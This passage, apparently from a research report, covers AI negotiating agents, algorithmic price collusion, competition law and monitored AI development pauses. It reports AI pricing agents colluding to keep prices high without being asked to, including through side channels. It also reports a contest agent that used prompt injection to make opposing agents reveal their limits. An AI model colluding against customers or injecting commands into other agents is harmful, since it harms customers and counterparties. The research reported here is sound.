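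A and B could keep the narrow auditor and let it return a further answer, "the agreement does not cover this case". That answer would send the matter to a joint committee of officials. The auditor could then reveal the problem with the new plant without ruling on it. B would have to accept that this answer might reveal something it wanted to hide, and A would still need B to have a reason to negotiate once the committee met.

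## Does an AI negotiator help both sides or only its owner?

An AI delegate can find terms that make a deal worth more to everyone, or it can win its owner a larger share of a deal that would have happened anyway. Experiments show that stronger delegates get better prices for their owners. There is less evidence that they help the other side, and most of it comes from negotiations over several issues, where each side can concede on one to gain on another.

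### A larger total or a larger share

Suppose a seller will accept no less than 60 for a machine and a buyer will pay up to 100. A sale at any price in between creates a total gain of 40. At 80, each side gains 20. If a better AI negotiator gets the buyer a price of 70 instead, the buyer gains 30 and the seller 10, but the total is still 40.

A tough delegate can even reduce the total gain. Suppose it gets a price of 65 whenever the talks succeed, but one negotiation in five fails. The buyer gains 0.8 × 35 = 28 on average, which is 8 more than at a price of 80, so it still has good reason to use the delegate. But the seller gains only 0.8 × 5 = 4 on average, and the average total falls from 40 to 32.

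To raise the two sides' combined gain, an AI negotiator has to save a sale that would have failed or find a term that is worth more to one side than it costs the other. If prompt payment is worth 10 to the seller and costs the buyer 3, including it raises the combined gain from 40 to 47. The buyer's negotiator may still secure most of the extra 7 for its owner.

### A competition between negotiating agents

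Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, measured both effects in a competition. They asked 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on the same cheap model, GPT-4o-mini, so only the instructions differed. Each agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. In one scenario, a buyer and a seller negotiated only the price of a chair. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, covered several issues, so the agents could trade concessions on one issue for gains on another.

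Another model rated each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and a focus on self-interest. In the cases with several issues, the two styles had different results:

| | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a deal | Higher | No significant difference |
| Own points when there was a deal | Fewer | More |
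| Joint value when there was a deal | No significant difference | Lower |

Warm agents earned more points overall because they reached more deals, even though they got less from each one. Dominant agents took a larger share of a smaller total. These are correlations, and the warm instructions may also have been better in other ways.

An employee of a company that sells AI negotiation systems wrote the agent that claimed the most value. The agent used prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages to make the other agent reveal its limits, and then pressed for terms close to those limits. The other agents' ratings of their experience put it in the bottom 4 per cent, which kept it from winning overall.

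The agent with the best combined results was instead told to work out its priorities, its walk-away price, the other side's likely aims and several possible strategies before it began, and to keep this analysis secret. It reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations, and ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and the 93rd for the value it claimed. An AI negotiator can therefore do well for its owner while also increasing the joint value.

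### When one side has a weaker model

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, varied the model instead of the instructions. Nine models bargained over the prices of real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The researchers tested five buyer budgets and stopped each negotiation after 30 rounds.

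To measure how much an owner loses by using a weak AI negotiator, Zhu and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing they studied. They used DeepSeek-R1 on both sides as the baseline, then replaced one side with a weaker model.

| Weaker model | Extra paid when it was the buyer | Reduction in price when it was the seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.1% | 14.1% |
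| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.1% | 6.9% |

The reductions are percentages of the price, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger. If a car costs a dealer 80 and would have sold for 100, a 14 per cent lower price cuts the profit from 20 to 6. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the percentages mostly reflect expensive properties.

OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer, winning the largest discounts as a buyer and holding its prices very well as a seller, but it closed fewer deals than average. GPT-4.1 made the highest total profit because it combined good prices with a reasonable number of sales.

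Some agents also made expensive mistakes despite clear instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its buyer's budget at a rate of about 12 per cent and sold below cost at a rate of about 8 per cent, while the best models stayed below 0.5 per cent on each measure. Some buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the retail price. Others kept haggling until time ran out, even after the seller had named its lowest price. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less hard, and their average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller than that of buyers with small budgets.

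Fixed price limits, like those proposed earlier for the inventor's and buyer's delegates, could prevent the worst of these errors, but they wouldn't make a weak delegate better at bargaining.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a field experiment in which AI agents bargained over the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who were given $100 each. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then bargained without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or a smaller model, Haiku 4.5. Only one of the four runs was real. It was an all-Opus run, and its agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

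For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Some of these deals might not have happened otherwise, but Opus agents may also have taken customers from Haiku agents.

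The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred their Opus result and 11 preferred their Haiku result, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample is small, but these people could compare the results side by side, which an agent's owner normally can't do.

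Anthropic also found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices or sales. Instructions mattered a great deal in the competition, perhaps because competitors had days to test and refine them, while Anthropic's employees mentioned their preferences in an interview of less than ten minutes. Anthropic was testing its own products on its own staff, so the result needs to be replicated elsewhere.

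### Walmart and its suppliers

Large firms already use AI negotiators that act for only one side. Martin Rand co-founded the software company Pactum after deciding to take the human out of at least one side of a negotiation, according to Fortune (2021). Walmart became one of its best-known customers.

About a fifth of Walmart's more than 100,000 suppliers had signed standard terms, often without negotiation. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* explains that hiring more buyers to negotiate with them would have cost more than it saved. Walmart's chatbot pilot covered goods and services the company uses rather than sells, such as shopping carts and fleet services, according to ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade event. Of about 100 suppliers invited, 89 took part. Walmart's buyers supplied the scenarios for Pactum's scripts, and the chatbot could offer a supplier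 more business in return for a discount.

Harvard Program on Negotiation's *Chatbot Negotiations* reports that the chatbot reached agreements with 64 per cent of the suppliers in an average of 11 days, and saved Walmart an average of 1.5 per cent. By late 2022, after Walmart had extended the programme to other countries, the chatbot was reaching agreements with 68 per cent of suppliers and saving an average of 3 per cent. These numbers come from the companies involved, and PYMNTS's *Walmart Reportedly Finds 75% of Vendors Prefer Negotiating With Chatbot* traces the later ones to a Pactum press release.

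It is much harder to tell what the suppliers gained. Suppose a supplier earns a profit of 10 on every 100 of sales. A discount of 1.5 per cent cuts this to 8.5, and the supplier must sell about 18 per cent more to make the same total profit. A discount of 3 per cent would require about 43 per cent more sales. Walmart's offers of growth may have been large enough for some suppliers, but the published savings don't show whether they were. Evidence of joint gains would have to include the suppliers' later sales and profits.

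Walmart also got more time to pay its bills. At an interest rate of 8 per cent a year, waiting another 30 days for payment costs a supplier about 0.7 per cent of the bill. Pactum advertises better payment terms as a benefit for another customer, Honeywell.

Suppliers liked some things about the chatbot, especially negotiating at their own pace. The Harvard Program on Negotiation reports that 83 per cent spoke favourably about the chatbot, but this counts only suppliers that closed a deal. The press release instead gives 83 per cent as the share that found it easy to use, which is a weaker endorsement. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* adds that suppliers want to compete on more than price. Those hoping to win new business often suspect that a buyer is using automated talks only to press its existing suppliers for discounts.

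Walmart has since given some of these systems more authority. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics, reports that Walmart's AI agrees to terms for restocking cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval, while a person still approves the final agreement at the shipping company Maersk.

### What Cicero was good at

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, was an early system that negotiated with people in ordinary language. It could do this only in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe. Players talk privately in pairs before they all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their promises.

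Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe how Cicero combined planning with dialogue:

1. **Predict the other players.** Cicero estimated what each player would do from the board and their conversations.
2. **Choose a plan.** It looked for the moves that would serve it best, given those predictions.
3. **Write messages.** A language model turned the plan into messages, including requests for help.
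4. **Filter them.** Other programs removed many messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the plan or gave away too much to an opponent.

Cicero predicted play by assuming that each player *i* wanted to maximise *u*<sub>i</sub> − *λD*<sub>i</sub>, where *u*<sub>i</sub> is the player's expected result and *D*<sub>i</sub> measures how far the player's behaviour departs from what people usually do in that position after such a conversation. A larger *λ* moves the prediction towards typical human play and away from whatever gives the player the best expected result. Cicero's predictions could therefore reflect both a player's promise and the player's reasons to break it.

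Cicero played 40 games in an online league against people who had not been told it was an AI. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, compared with 12.4 per cent for the 82 people it faced, and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once.

Later tests suggest that Cicero's planning mattered more than its diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games in which copies of Cicero played each other with different abilities to communicate. Even the best form of communication added only about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, a difference that could be due to chance. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. Communication might matter more against people, which these games did not test.

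Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games that included humans. Cicero won 20, but copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. Cicero succeeded in 10.9 per cent of its attempts to persuade a person to change a move, while people succeeded with each other 21.1 per cent of the time. Cicero also seemed to break fewer promises to people than they broke to each other, though only about half of the broken promises that the detection software flagged were real.

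Cicero's strength in planning doesn't show that it helped its partners. Diplomacy players may gain together for a while, but they compete for a fixed number of supply centres.

### What unequal delegates could do to governments

None of these experiments involved governments, but the earlier war example shows what could happen if only one state had a good aid. Suppose state A's new system works out whether war would cost B 10 or 30:

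| B's true cost of war | What A does without the system | What A does with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10, but A thinks 30 is more likely | Demands 90, and B fights. A gets 50 and B gets 30 | Demands 70, and B accepts. A gets 70 and B gets 30 |
| 30, but A thinks 10 is more likely | Demands 70, and B accepts. A gets 70 and B gets 30 | Demands 90, and B accepts. A gets 90 and B gets 10 |

In the first case the system prevents a war, but A gets the whole benefit. In the second its only effect is to take 20 from B. B therefore has good reason to fear A's system, even though it can make war less likely, and may respond by hiding more.

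Speed could also favour the side with the better delegate. According to the press release about Walmart, Pactum's system can negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at once. In a conference of 100 countries, a delegate working at that scale could sound out every other country about possible coalitions while a small delegation was still waiting for instructions from home. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the five-minute negotiating turns helped hide Cicero's mistakes. Governments could reduce the advantage of speed by agreeing on a minimum time between offers, so that officials on both sides could consider each one.

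A state may buy a delegate mainly because its rival has one. Suppose two states each expect to gain 20 from a negotiation. A delegate costs 3 and moves 8 from the other side to its owner, unless the other side also has one. The first number in each pair is A's gain:

| | B has no delegate | B buys a delegate |
|---|---|---|
| **A has no delegate** | 20, 20 | 12, 25 |
| **A buys a delegate** | 25, 12 | 17, 17 |

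Each state does better by buying a delegate whatever the other does, but when both buy one, each ends up 3 worse off than if neither had. Both would be better off than with no delegates if the two delegates together found terms that neither delegation would have found, provided those terms added more than 6 to the total and the states shared the gain equally. Whether delegates can add that much seems to depend partly on how their owners instruct them, since dominant agents in the competition created less joint value.

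The states could instead share a neutral mediator, if they could agree on one.

### Could cheap delegates help the weaker side?

A large company or a rich government already has skilled negotiators, so an AI delegate may add little. A small supplier or a poor country may have nobody who can study a long contract or compare hundreds of possible terms, so it could gain more from the same delegate. The seabed negotiations are a partial precedent, since the MIT team tested proposals for any party that asked, including those without their own economists.

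Vaccaro and colleagues' results give this idea some support. The best all-round agent used a cheap model, and its main advantage was careful preparation, which other users could copy. But all its opponents ran on the same model, so the competition didn't show that good instructions can make up for a weaker one. In Anthropic's experiment, the choice of model mattered more than the style people asked for.

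Zhu and colleagues found that larger models in the same family got better deals both as buyers and as sellers. They warn that people who rely on a small model on their own device could lose money to merchants with more powerful systems. But the weak buyers in their main comparison paid only about 2 per cent extra, which may be less than a person with no help would lose, though they did not test people bargaining without an agent.

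Even a delegate as good as the other side's can't remove every disadvantage. In the machine example, the seller's lowest price was 60 because it had no better offer. If its delegate found another customer willing to pay 75, the first buyer would have to offer more than 75. Searching for alternatives could therefore help a small firm more than skilful argument would. Searching would do less for a state in a border dispute or for a supplier that sells nearly everything to Walmart.

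Researchers could test this directly by giving AI delegates to a random selection of small suppliers before they negotiated with a large buyer's chatbot. A year later, they could compare these suppliers' prices, sales and profits with those of suppliers that negotiated alone. They would also need the buyer's results to see whether the delegates had increased the two sides' combined gains or only won back part of the buyer's discount.

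## When does AI coordination between firms become collusion?

An agreement that helps both parties can still harm people outside it. If two competing firms stop undercutting each other, both earn more and their customers pay higher prices. Competition law is meant to prevent such arrangements, but in simulations pricing software has kept prices high without an agreement between firms. The same law may discourage cooperation that would help the public, such as AI companies warning each other about dangerous faults.

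### How two firms can keep a price high

Suppose firms A and B sell the same product, which costs each of them 10 to make. Every week 100 customers buy one unit each. Each firm can charge 20 or 18. If their prices are equal they split the customers, and if one is cheaper it gets 80 of them. The table shows their weekly profits, with A's first:

| | B charges 20 | B charges 18 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 20** | 500, 500 | 200, 640 |
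| **A charges 18** | 640, 200 | 400, 400 |

In a single week, each firm earns more by charging 18, whatever the other charges, so both charge 18 and earn 400 each. If both charged 20, they would earn 500 each, but their combined gain of 200 would come entirely from customers, who would each pay 2 more.

The firms can reach the higher price if they compete every week. A charges 20 for as long as B does, and switches permanently to 18 once it sees B undercut. Economists call this a grim trigger strategy. Suppose B values profit earned next week at 0.9 times the same profit earned this week. Charging 20 forever is then worth 500/(1 − 0.9) = 5,000 to B. If B undercuts and A responds a week later, B gets 640 once and 400 every week after that, which is worth 4,240. B therefore keeps its price at 20, even though the firms have never spoken.

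Whether undercutting pays depends on how quickly A notices. If A takes five weeks to respond, undercutting is worth 4,983 to B, which still isn't enough. If A takes six weeks, undercutting is worth about 5,125 and B will do it. Fast monitoring discourages cheating, as it does in an arms control agreement, but here the public benefits from the cheating. Software that checks a rival's prices every few minutes makes undercutting much less attractive.

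### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would discover such a strategy by themselves. They used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a score for each action it could take in each situation. The situation was the pair of prices that two simulated firms had charged in the previous period. With 15 possible prices, this gave 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each period, a program updated the score of the price it had just charged:

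new score = (1 − *α*) × old score + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best score in the next situation)

Here *α* sets how fast the program learns and *δ* sets how much weight it gives future profit. The programs began by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to choosing the price with the highest score. They had no instruction to collude and could communicate only through their prices.

Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0 per cent, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100 per cent, the profit a monopolist owning both firms would earn. Across a wide range of settings, the programs reached 70 to 90 per cent.

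High prices alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have failed to learn that undercutting pays. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. In cases where both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price by about 13 per cent in response. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's long-run profit by 3 to 4 per cent on average, and was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits (*δ* = 0.35), their score on the profit scale fell to 16 per cent. Programs without memory, which could not punish a price cut, also gained little.

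With three firms the profit measure still reached 64 per cent, and with four it reached 56 per cent. But the programs learned very slowly. In one typical setting their behaviour took 850,000 periods on average to stabilise, or about eight years at five minutes a period, although prices began to rise much earlier. Training a program in a simulation first would only partly solve this. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the profit measure fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

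### Language models that avoid price wars

A language model needs no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 into almost the same simulated market for 300 periods. They told each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating with the competitor. Each copy saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself.

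The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One repeated that profit was the main goal, while the other mentioned that a lower price than the competitor's usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2:

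| | Average price | Average profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, reminded that lower prices sell more | 1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-5.2, told to focus on profit | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.75 |

GPT-5.2 reached about 43 per cent on Calvano's scale, well below the Q-learning programs, but it took only 300 periods instead of the hundreds of thousands they needed.

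To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues went back to early points in the GPT-4 runs and replaced the model's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The model then set prices higher, by about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup. When the sentence was about undercutting instead, the model set them lower by a similar amount. Reasoning about how to avoid a price war therefore seems to partly explain the high prices.

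The evidence that the models punish each other is weaker than it was for Q-learning. When the competitor's price fell by 1, a model with the profit-focused instructions cut its own price by only about 0.10 in the next period, and a model with the other instructions cut its price by about 0.02. These figures are correlations from ordinary play, without a forced price cut to test the response.

The results suggest that regulators would find it hard to police the instructions given to models. Neither version of the instructions looks suspicious, and when Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the instructions would lead a seller to collude, it said no. Telling the models to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder, left the average price almost unchanged. Fish and colleagues also cite an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which models could communicate by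 means other than prices and used those means to collude.

*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models can also divide a market between them instead of competing for all of it, as they did in a simulation with several products.

### Does collusion survive when the firms differ?

In most of these simulations, the competitors were copies of the same system. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used different kinds of agents, all based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed a patient agent to maximise profit over a long period and a short-sighted one to focus on immediate profit.

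| Competitors | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on its competitor's past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion weakened when the agents had different goals, data or methods, and almost disappeared with five firms. A difference in model size didn't help customers, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Other differences may not help much either. When Fish and colleagues gave two firms different versions of the instructions, both still charged more than the competitive price, though the agent that remembered to undercut earned more.

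Keppo and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should value variety in pricing software. That variety could be hard to preserve, since firms have good reason to buy whichever product works best.

### Evidence from real markets

There is far less evidence outside simulations. Keppo and colleagues report that Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations and found that pricing algorithms raised profit margins only when all local competitors had adopted them. This pattern fits collusion better than it fits efficiency gains at individual stations. Fish and colleagues cite a finding by Adams and colleagues that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That could happen without collusion if the software were better at identifying customers who would pay more.

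Nobody has comparable evidence for language models. Delta Air Lines has said it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, but Keppo and colleagues consider such uses too recent to have produced enough public data. Real markets also have changing costs and new competitors. Calvano and colleagues found that a third firm entering and leaving at random hindered collusion more than any other change they simulated, although profits stayed well above the competitive level.

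### RealPage and the landlords' data

The best-known legal case is the US government's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. According to the complaint, which Common Dreams quotes, competing landlords agreed to give RealPage nonpublic information about their rents and other lease terms, which RealPage used to train and run the software. The government alleged that this reduced competition between landlords and helped RealPage to monopolise the market for such software. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* adds that the software had features to limit rent cuts, and that RealPage held meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information.

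RealPage acted much like an AI mediator, receiving private information from every party and recommending terms to each. Protected hardware that stopped landlords from seeing each other's leases would not have helped tenants, because the harm would come from the recommendations.

On 24 November 2025, RealPage and the government proposed a settlement with these main terms:

- **Recommending rents:** RealPage must stop using competitors' nonpublic data when the software calculates a rent.
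- **Training the software:** It may train its models only on nonpublic data that is at least a year old, according to CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent Software*.
- **Local detail:** It may not use geographic models that cover an area smaller than a state, as Real Estate News' *RealPage, DOJ reach settlement in antitrust lawsuit* (2025) reports.
- **Gathering and discussing data:** The Department of Justice says that RealPage may not survey landlords by phone or email for its pricing products, or discuss pricing strategies with them.
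- **Automatic acceptance:** The software may accept its own recommendations only if the landlord switches that feature on.

Under the settlement, a court-appointed monitor would check RealPage's compliance, and the company would help the government in its case against property managers that had used the software. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and would pay no damages, according to Newsday. The settlement needed a judge's approval and did not end separate lawsuits by states and tenants.

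The limits on data are sensible because software can learn from year-old leases how rents change with the seasons, but little about current rents at the building across the street. But a critic quoted by Common Dreams objected that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The simulations support part of this concern, since both the Q-learning programs and the language models kept prices high using only prices everyone could see.

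### What the law forbids

In the United States, the main federal law against collusion, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, bans agreements that restrain trade, such as price fixing. Two firms that agree on a price break the law whether they agree in person or through a shared program. If each firm only watches the other's price and responds, there may be no agreement to prosecute. Calvano and colleagues note that competition policy usually targets explicit agreements, partly because enforcers have thought it is very hard for people to collude without one.

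In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned firms not to rely on this, saying that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Calvano and colleagues suggest that investigators could obtain a firm's program and test how it reacts to price cuts, which they could never do with a human manager.

California has gone further with a law known as AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price or other commercial term. The law has three main effects:

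- It bans the use or distribution of such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.
- It bans using or distributing one while coercing someone else to adopt its recommendation.
- It makes lawsuits easier to start. Morgan Lewis (2025) explains that plaintiffs in federal court generally have to present facts that rule out independent action. Under California's law they need only make a conspiracy plausible.

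The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reads AB 325 as covering competitors' data even if it is public. On that reading, the ban is broader than the RealPage settlement, but it still applies only where there is a conspiracy or coercion. Legislators dropped a provision in an early version of the bill that would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on nonpublic competitor data. According to an analysis on Mondaq, AB 325 therefore probably doesn't forbid much that was legal before.

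Firms that use their own pricing tools are also unaffected, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. This seems to exempt two firms that each build a program and end up with high prices, as in Calvano's simulation. Two firms that each write their own instructions for the same commercial language model are a harder case, because a court would have to decide whether they share an algorithm.

The European Union's ban on collusion, in Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, likewise applies only if firms coordinate in some way. DLA Piper's *Can GenAI providers bear antitrust liability under EU law?* (2026) explains that an AI company may also break the law by knowingly helping others to collude, even if it doesn't compete in their market. Evidence that it knew might include marketing the tool for that purpose or ignoring complaints. Knowledge would be much harder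 to show if a general-purpose model raised prices without anyone asking it to.

### Sharing safety information between AI companies

Competition law allows some cooperation between rivals. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argues that US authorities should ask whether a collaboration is likely to restrict output, coordinate prices, exclude rivals or suppress innovation. An AI company does none of these by telling another how to stop users from extracting weapons advice from a model, but the two may do several if they also compare launch dates and prices.

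Companies have had little official guidance on when cooperation becomes collusion. Just Security reports that in late 2024 US authorities withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and that employees of leading AI developers often say their own lawyers discourage cooperation. In February 2026 the authorities asked for comments on new guidance.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) responded by asking for safe harbours (specified kinds of cooperation that the authorities would not challenge) for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, suggests that Congress could instead copy an existing exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. It argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter cautious companies from cooperating.

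It is hard to know how much cooperation the fear of competition law has prevented. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that competition law may help explain this limit. The companies also had commercial reasons to keep unreleased models secret, and a company that doesn't want to help a rival could use the law as an excuse.

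An exemption also carries a risk, because companies could use safety meetings to discuss business. Forethought lists collusion by AI companies against the rest of society among the possible harms of better coordination tools. A supervised exchange could reduce this risk with rules similar to those in the RealPage settlement:

- **A fixed list of subjects:** Companies could report incidents, security weaknesses and test methods, but not prices, customers, costs or launch plans.
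- **An independent operator:** Someone outside the companies would receive the reports, remove commercial details and pass on the warnings. An AI system could help with the editing, provided that people checked a sample of its work.
- **Open membership:** Smaller developers would get the same warnings, so that the largest companies couldn't use the exchange to exclude them.
- **Records and an end date:** Competition authorities could inspect every message, and the exemption would expire unless the government renewed it.

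Under Article 101(3), European law allows cooperation that restricts competition if it brings economic or technical benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. *Artificial Intelligence & Antitrust* (2021) examines AI safety cooperation under these rules and suggests ways to reduce conflicts with them. Warnings about security faults should meet these conditions fairly easily, because they help users and leave companies free to compete.

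### Agreeing to slow down

An agreement on the pace of AI development is much harder to defend, since its purpose is to delay products. A later Lawfare article treats a coordinated pause as the most acute form of the legal problem. It quotes a leading AI company as saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. The company's statement has the same structure as A's offer to charge 20 for as long as B does. Monitoring and the threat of retaliation could sustain a slower pace just as they sustain a high price.

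A pause differs in that it might also protect the public. Suppose the leading companies consider delaying their next models by six months, which would cost customers $3 billion in lost benefits. If the delay cut the chance of a $100 billion disaster by five percentage points, it would be worth $5 billion to the public, which exceeds the loss to customers. If it cut the chance by only one point, it would be worth $1 billion and wouldn't justify that loss. Either way, the companies might save $2 billion by spending less on their race, so they would want the delay and have reason to exaggerate the danger.

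Supporters of a pause can reply that competition creates the danger, because a company that slows down alone loses business to a less careful rival. Opponents can answer that rivalry also brings customers better models. In March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, praised the way AI companies kept overtaking one another, according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). He was arguing that competition authorities should be wary of intervening in AI, but a pause would suspend that rivalry.

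The companies shouldn't settle this disagreement themselves. A public authority could estimate the danger from the companies' confidential test results, set the conditions for starting and ending a pause, and forbid any discussion of prices. It could also impose the same limit on every developer by law, and then the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

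## Would rivals adopt these aids and keep their agreements?

No court can enforce an agreement between rival governments, so each has to deter the other from cheating. Monitoring deters cheating only if it reveals the cheating while the victim can still do something about it, and the potential cheat believes the victim will. A government also won't sign unless the agreement is worth more to it than the burden of monitoring.

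In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) builds these requirements into a mathematical model of a pause in developing the most capable AI systems. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wanted a way to test plans such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040.

### The temptation to advance in secret

Suppose state A leads in AI and state B is six months behind. They agree to stop improving their systems for 36 months while they continue safety research. Gan gives survival a value of 1 to each country. Strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one of them gets away with a secret advance. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value.

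| Outcome for one country | Chance of catastrophe | Value without catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It advances in secret and the rival doesn't respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1.0 instead of the 2.5 it would get if both waited. Monitoring helps if A can discover B's secret programme and restart its own before B overtakes it. If A restarts, both countries get the race payoff of 1.0. A would get only 0.6 if it kept waiting, so B should expect it to restart.

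The response window, *w*, is the number of months A has to act after B starts to cheat. If monitoring discovers secret programmes at an average rate of *m* per month, it finds B's programme in time with probability 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>. B gets 1.0 if A finds the programme in time and 3.2 if A doesn't. Cheating stops being worthwhile once B's chance of escaping falls to (2.5 − 1.0)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 68 per cent. Gan's deterrence condition is therefore that *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.

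The participation condition sets a maximum for *m*. The pause is worth 1.5 more than the race to each country, but monitoring reduces that advantage by 27*m*, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause the window is 12 months, and an *m* of 0.032 is enough to deter B. This deterrence is surprisingly weak, because monitoring at that rate would catch B in time in only 32 per cent of cases. Even the highest rate that the countries would pay for would catch B in time in slightly less than half of cases. A 90 per cent chance would require an *m* of about 0.19, more than three times that maximum. Deterrence in the model therefore depends on B weighing the odds correctly. A government that overrated its ability to hide a programme might cheat anyway.

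### Why growing computing power shortens the response window

B needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag because about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from A. That help fades as B approaches A's level, and B has to rely on its own slower research.

During the pause, however, both countries keep installing chips. In Gan's example, computing power doubles every six months, so if B starts cheating after 24 months, it has 16 times as much as it had at the start. Extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so B's own research is only about four times as productive. B would then catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12, even though both sides kept the agreement until B cheated and A's visible lead had not changed.

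| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed to deter B | Payoff from pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

After 24 months, the countries could still deter each other, but the monitoring would leave each of them with 0.70, less than the 1.0 they would get from racing. The window reaches its critical length of 6.89 months at month 18.9, which is the last point at which the agreement is worth keeping for both. Other assumptions move this date:

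| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| A needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| A needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| B does as much safety research as A, and A can verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
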